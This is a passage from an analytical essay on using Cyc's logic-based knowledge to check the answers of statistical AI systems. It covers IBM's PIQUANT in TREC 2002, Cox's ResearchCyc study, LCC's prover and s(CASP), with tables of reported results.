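- Cyc could look for a chain of reasons behind something that a statistical method had found.

Cycorp had already tried the last of these with the Cleveland Clinic, in the project that looked for biological explanations of links between mutations and diseases. Cyc's explanations generally led to further predictions. For example, its explanation for early osteoporosis implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the clinic's database. Checking such predictions is a better safeguard than having a readable argument, because a false explanation will often imply something that the data don't show. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many explanations passed such tests.

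Some of these suggestions would undermine others. Suppose Cyc and a language model are each wrong about 10 per cent of statements. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only 1 per cent, and comparing their answers reveals the other mistakes because the systems disagree. But if the language model has trained on Cyc's conclusions, or Cyc has taken assertions from the language model, they could share most of their mistakes, and comparing them would not reveal those.

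### How a check works

Lenat and Marcus describe the cross-checking only in outline. The cholera case shows what it would involve:

1. The learned system proposes an answer. For a patient with cholera, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline.
2. A translator turns this into logic: the patient has cholera, will receive tetracycline and will receive no other treatment.
3. An inference engine looks for a contradiction. The knowledge base contains default rules that cholera causes severe fluid loss, and that severe fluid loss is fatal unless someone replaces the fluid. It also contains a rule that treatment should keep the patient alive, which the plan violates.
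4. The program keeps the answer, rejects it, or sends it back with the reason so that the learned system can try again.

Often the engine will find neither a contradiction nor an argument in favour of an answer, and the designer has to decide whether to keep it. Keeping such answers preserves the learned system's confident errors, while rejecting them makes the combined system as narrow as the knowledge base.

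The translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. If it leaves out "no other treatment", it states only that a cholera patient will receive tetracycline. This contradicts nothing, so the program keeps the answer. The recommendation was dangerous because of what it omitted, and a translator can easily miss something the English doesn't mention.

A missing rule has the same effect. Without the rule about fluid loss, the check would pass the prescription just as MYCIN did.

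The check can also reject a correct answer. If the patient is already on a drip, tetracycline may be the only treatment still needed, but the engine will reject that answer unless someone has recorded the drip. Lenat and Marcus suggest being suspicious of a language model's prediction when no logical argument supports it, and of Cyc's conclusion when hardly any text contains an example of it. Both rules are sensible in ordinary cases, but a correct conclusion about a situation that nobody has encoded or written about would look suspicious under both.

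### How many people live in Maryland?

IBM tried a check of this kind two decades ago in a question-answering system called PIQUANT. Chu-Carroll, Ferrucci and colleagues explain in *Hybridization in Question Answering Systems* that people use their knowledge of the world to rule out absurd answers, such as 300 tons for the weight of a grey wolf. They wanted Cyc to do the same for PIQUANT.

PIQUANT searched a large collection of text and ranked the possible answers it found. For some questions about quantities, it then sent Cyc the kind of quantity, the thing it belonged to and the proposed number. Cyc returned one of three verdicts:

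| Verdict | When Cyc gave it | What PIQUANT did |
|---|---|---|
| In range | The number was within 10% of Cyc's own figure | Became more confident in the answer |
| Out of range | The number was outside the acceptable range | Dropped the answer and tried the next |
| Don't know | Cyc lacked information about the thing or the quantity | Made no change |

In 2002 IBM entered PIQUANT in TREC, a contest run by the US standards institute NIST, with and without the check against Cyc. One of the 500 questions asked for the population of Maryland. PIQUANT's first choice was 50,000, because an article about nutria, a large rodent, said "Maryland's population is 50,000 and growing rapidly". Cyc's figure was about 5.3 million, so PIQUANT rejected 50,000 and gave its next acceptable answer, 5.1 million, which was correct.

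Chu-Carroll, Prager and colleagues report the results in *A Multi-Strategy and Multi-Source Approach to Question Answering*. The table's last column is a score from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to the answers a system is most confident of.

| Version of PIQUANT | Correct answers | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| One text collection | 28.2% | 0.466 |
| Three text collections | 33.8% | 0.534 |
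| Two text collections and a second, statistical system | 35.6% | 0.586 |
| The same with the Cyc check | 35.8% | 0.588 |

Checking answers against Cyc raised PIQUANT's number of correct answers from 178 to 179, and the extra one was Maryland. PIQUANT queried Cyc on only 3 of the 500 questions, and Cyc contained the relevant knowledge for only one of them. PIQUANT failed to identify several other questions that were suitable for the check.

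After improving the system, IBM's team ran the same questions again, and this time PIQUANT used the check on 16 of them. Cyc rejected 122 wrong answers and no correct ones, but this put only one additional correct answer in first place. Rejecting wrong answers can move a correct one into first place only if the list contains one. Cyc rejected an average of nearly eight answers per question, and that many rejections are a good reason for the system to abstain instead of offering the next answer on the list.

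Cyc's approvals were much less reliable than its rejections. Of the seven first-place answers it approved, three were wrong. Approval raised PIQUANT's confidence considerably, so the check probably made the system more confident in those three wrong answers. Seven answers are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a number can be close to Cyc's figure and still be wrong.

The absence of false rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 questions can't have had many correct answers to reject. As described, the check didn't account for dates. If someone had asked for Maryland's population in 1900, which was about 1.2 million, Cyc would have compared the correct answer with a modern figure and probably rejected it.

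The Maryland example hardly needed common sense, since an almanac contains the same figure. Cyc could sometimes use a reasonable range for a whole class of things, which is closer to what Lenat had in mind. A person can likewise reject 300 tons as the weight of a grey wolf without looking it up. Chu-Carroll and colleagues also point out that PIQUANT could have avoided the Maryland mistake by considering the rest of the article. Current language models routinely do this, so they would probably not need Cyc to recognize that the article was giving the population of nutria.

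### A cheaper way to abstain

PIQUANT also had a much simpler safeguard. Some of the contest's questions had no answer in the text collection, and the correct response was to say so. IBM's team set a confidence threshold using questions from the previous year, and PIQUANT replaced every answer whose confidence fell below it with "no answer".

Chu-Carroll and colleagues report that the threshold affected 147 questions. Of these, 29 had no answer in the collection, and PIQUANT had answered another 9 correctly. The other 109 must have had an answer that PIQUANT got wrong. The threshold therefore produced a net gain of 20 questions under the contest's scoring and removed 109 wrong answers, without using any knowledge of wolves or populations.

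The comparison is a little unfair to Cyc. The threshold applied to every question, and it catches only answers that the system already doubts. Cyc was meant to catch wrong answers that the system did not doubt, such as a figure for Maryland's population taken from a clear sentence about its rodents.

IBM's team later estimated that the Cyc check could have helped with 13 per cent of questions if PIQUANT had analysed them better. The next table shows why this share matters. It applies the same penalties as before to the invented system that gets 60 of 100 unforeseen cases right and 40 wrong. In this example, the check catches 80 per cent of the errors it can judge and rejects 5 per cent of the right answers. The system abstains whenever the check rejects an answer.

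| Share of answers the check can judge | Wrong answers left | Right answers lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | −740 |
| 3% | 39 | 0.1 | −722 |
| 13% | 36 | 0.4 | −662 |
| 50% | 24 | 1.5 | −439 |
| All | 8 | 3 | −138 |

Even if the check could judge every answer, the system would score slightly below −100, the score of a system that declined to answer anything. For a much better learned system, false alarms become the main problem. If fewer than about 0.65 per cent of its answers were wrong, the same check would lower its score.

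IBM rebuilt PIQUANT for the 2004 contest. *IBM's PIQUANT II in TREC2004* (Chu-Carroll, Czuba and colleagues, 2004) includes a diagram of the new system with six components that propose answers and others that combine and justify them, but no Cyc check. The new system also stopped abstaining and gave its best answer to every question.

### When a pitcher is only a jug

The check depends on translating ordinary English into Cyc's terms and on Cyc having the right knowledge. Cox (2005) examined both in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, using a Stanford program that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Cox picked 20 correct inferences that the program had wrongly rejected and that each seemed to need only a small piece of common sense, then looked for that piece in ResearchCyc. The table gives some of the results.

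| What the text says | What follows | What Cox found in ResearchCyc |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Glavine is an Atlanta Braves pitcher | He plays for the Braves | No baseball teams, and "pitcher" meant only a jug |
| A bullet fired by John Hinckley wounded Reagan | Hinckley shot Reagan | The detailed entry for "shoot" was about taking pictures |
| A group is holding tourists hostage | The group kidnapped them | Both are crimes, but nothing linked them more closely |
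| Clinton appointed Woolsey director of intelligence | Woolsey is the director | An entry only for appointing ambassadors |
| Hepburn won four Academy Awards | She won four Oscars | No entry for either name |

ResearchCyc provided clearly useful information in perhaps two of the 20 cases. It linked treating a patient to helping someone, and "EU" to the European Union.

This was an early release, and Cox couldn't get Cyc's own language tools to work. Stanford's program had already failed the cases, so they were harder than average. Because every inference in the exercise was correct, we can't tell from it how well Cyc would have rejected false ones. Still, the results suggest why IBM's check so rarely contributed anything.

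A wrong translation can also look well formed. As Cox prints it, ResearchCyc's pattern for "buy" followed by "from" makes the subject of the sentence the seller. It would translate "John bought a car from Paul" as John selling the car to Paul. The error may be a copying slip, but an inference engine would reason from the wrong translation just as it would from the correct one.

Language models have made it much easier to translate English into a formal language. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL, Cyc's formal language, a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed Cyc's staff at first glance, but they then noticed that it described the date as touching the object, gave several relations the wrong names, and had no term for "you". GPT-3 is long obsolete, and current models are far better at writing formal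 languages.

Lenat and Marcus also suggested a way to train the translator. Cyc can already turn its assertions into rather stilted English. A language model could translate these sentences back into CycL, and a program could correct it by comparing the result with the original assertion. This would provide a practically unlimited supply of exercises with known answers. But the exercises would cover only what Cyc can already express, so success on them would be weak evidence that the model could translate sentences that need a concept Cyc lacks.

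Better translation would fix the error with "pitcher" but would not supply the missing assertions about baseball teams. A language model could write those assertions, but Cyc would then partly be checking the model's answers against the model's own output.

### A prover that did raise the score

Written knowledge helped another system in the 2002 contest much more. Language Computer Corporation (LCC), a company in Texas, answered 415 of the 500 questions correctly, compared with PIQUANT's 179. Its system included a logic prover, and LCC's researchers found that the system answered only 317 correctly without the prover. The tests of Cyc in the Gulf crisis and the chemistry exam lacked this kind of comparison.

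The prover's knowledge came mainly from WordNet, whose short dictionary definitions LCC had turned into logic, partly by hand and partly by program. The prover tried to show that a passage answered the question. If it failed, it dropped parts of the question one at a time until it succeeded or the proof became too weak to accept.

One question was about the deepest lake in America, and a passage described Crater Lake in Oregon as "the nation's deepest lake". The prover linked "America" to "nation" through a chain of definitions in which America is a North American country, a North American country is a country, and a country is a nation. This link is useful but loose, because a similar chain leads from any country to "nation". The prover could have used an article about Russia's deepest lake to reach a wrong answer with an equally good proof.

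LCC's knowledge was shallower than Cyc's, but the prover could use it on about two-fifths of the questions, while PIQUANT consulted Cyc on fewer than 1 per cent. For most of the contest's questions, rough connections between ordinary words evidently helped more than a careful theory of the world that PIQUANT could seldom use.

LCC's system was right more than twice as often as PIQUANT, but that doesn't mean it was less brittle, because its confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers to trust. Chu-Carroll and colleagues calculated how well each system ranked its answers by confidence, on a scale where 0 is no better than a random order and 1 is perfect. PIQUANT scored 0.625 and LCC's system scored 0.168.

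### A smaller reasoner

In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept much of Lenat and Marcus's argument but not their choice of Cyc. They object that Cyc is proprietary and that its more than 1,100 reasoners make it too complicated. They propose a free program, s(CASP), which, like Cyc, works backwards from a question using default rules.

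The program also distinguishes between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. A checker needs this distinction because the first is a reason to abstain and the second is a reason to reject the statement.

Unlike Lenat and Marcus, they can cite working systems that combine s(CASP) with language models. One is a chatbot that recommends restaurants. The language model turns what the customer says into logical statements about food, budget and so on, and s(CASP) works out what information is still missing. Before storing a new statement, the chatbot checks that it is consistent with the conversation so far and with the knowledge base. If not, the chatbot discards the statement or asks the customer to clarify.

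When two statements seem to conflict, asking the user is usually much safer than discarding one. Suppose a customer says she is vegetarian and then asks for somewhere that serves good steak. If the program discards her request, it misses a true but unusual fact: she is taking her father out to dinner. A single question would reveal this. In an emergency, there may be nobody to ask and no time for an answer.

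The chatbot steers irrelevant remarks back to restaurants, a reasonable way to handle the limits of its knowledge. But its competence is as narrow as an expert system's, though its English is much better. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that programmers often keep such logic programs small and specialised for speed, which leaves out important context. Another of their systems plans household tasks in a simulated home, which supplies much of that context. It often reasons in under a second, even with a large program.

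s(CASP)'s developers rate three approaches against Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements for trustworthy AI and two they added. By their count, s(CASP) fully meets 17 of the 18, Cyc meets 7 and deep learning meets 4. These ratings are their own judgements of what each approach can do, not measurements of how often it fails. They give s(CASP) full marks for broad and deep knowledge and Cyc none, on the grounds that s(CASP) can take in knowledge from data, simulations and language models, whereas people have to write Cyc's by hand. This would give s(CASP) a way to acquire common sense, but it doesn't come with a store of it.

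Gilpin and colleagues have applied such checks to machine perception, using monitors with hand-made knowledge bases to flag implausible descriptions of what a machine has seen. Such a monitor might have helped in the Cruise crash by flagging the change when the pedestrian vanished from the software's picture of the scene. But strange things happen on roads, and a monitor that dismissed a loose horse on a freeway as a perception error would be dangerous. It would be better for the monitor to make the car more cautious than to discard the detection.

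### Knowledge that makes no difference

A separate doubt about Lenat and Marcus's idea of training language models on Cyc's conclusions is that a learned model may improve after receiving written knowledge without making much use of its content. Comparing the model with and without the knowledge can't rule this out, because adding knowledge often changes the model's design and training too.

Altering the knowledge is a stricter test of whether a model uses it. If a model relies on the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases, its answers should get worse when someone replaces it with a false one. In 2021 Raman and colleagues altered the knowledge graphs (facts stored as links between pairs of things) supplied to learned models. The models largely kept their performance, so their good scores were weak evidence that they had been using the facts in the graphs.

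Those models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. But it means that anyone who claims Cyc's statements make a language model less brittle should also train a copy on false statements of the same length and form, and show that the copy does worse on unforeseen cases.

A separate check like PIQUANT's is less open to this objection, because the written knowledge directly determines the verdict. If someone had changed Cyc's population figure for Maryland to 50,000, Cyc would have approved the nutria count and rejected the correct answer.
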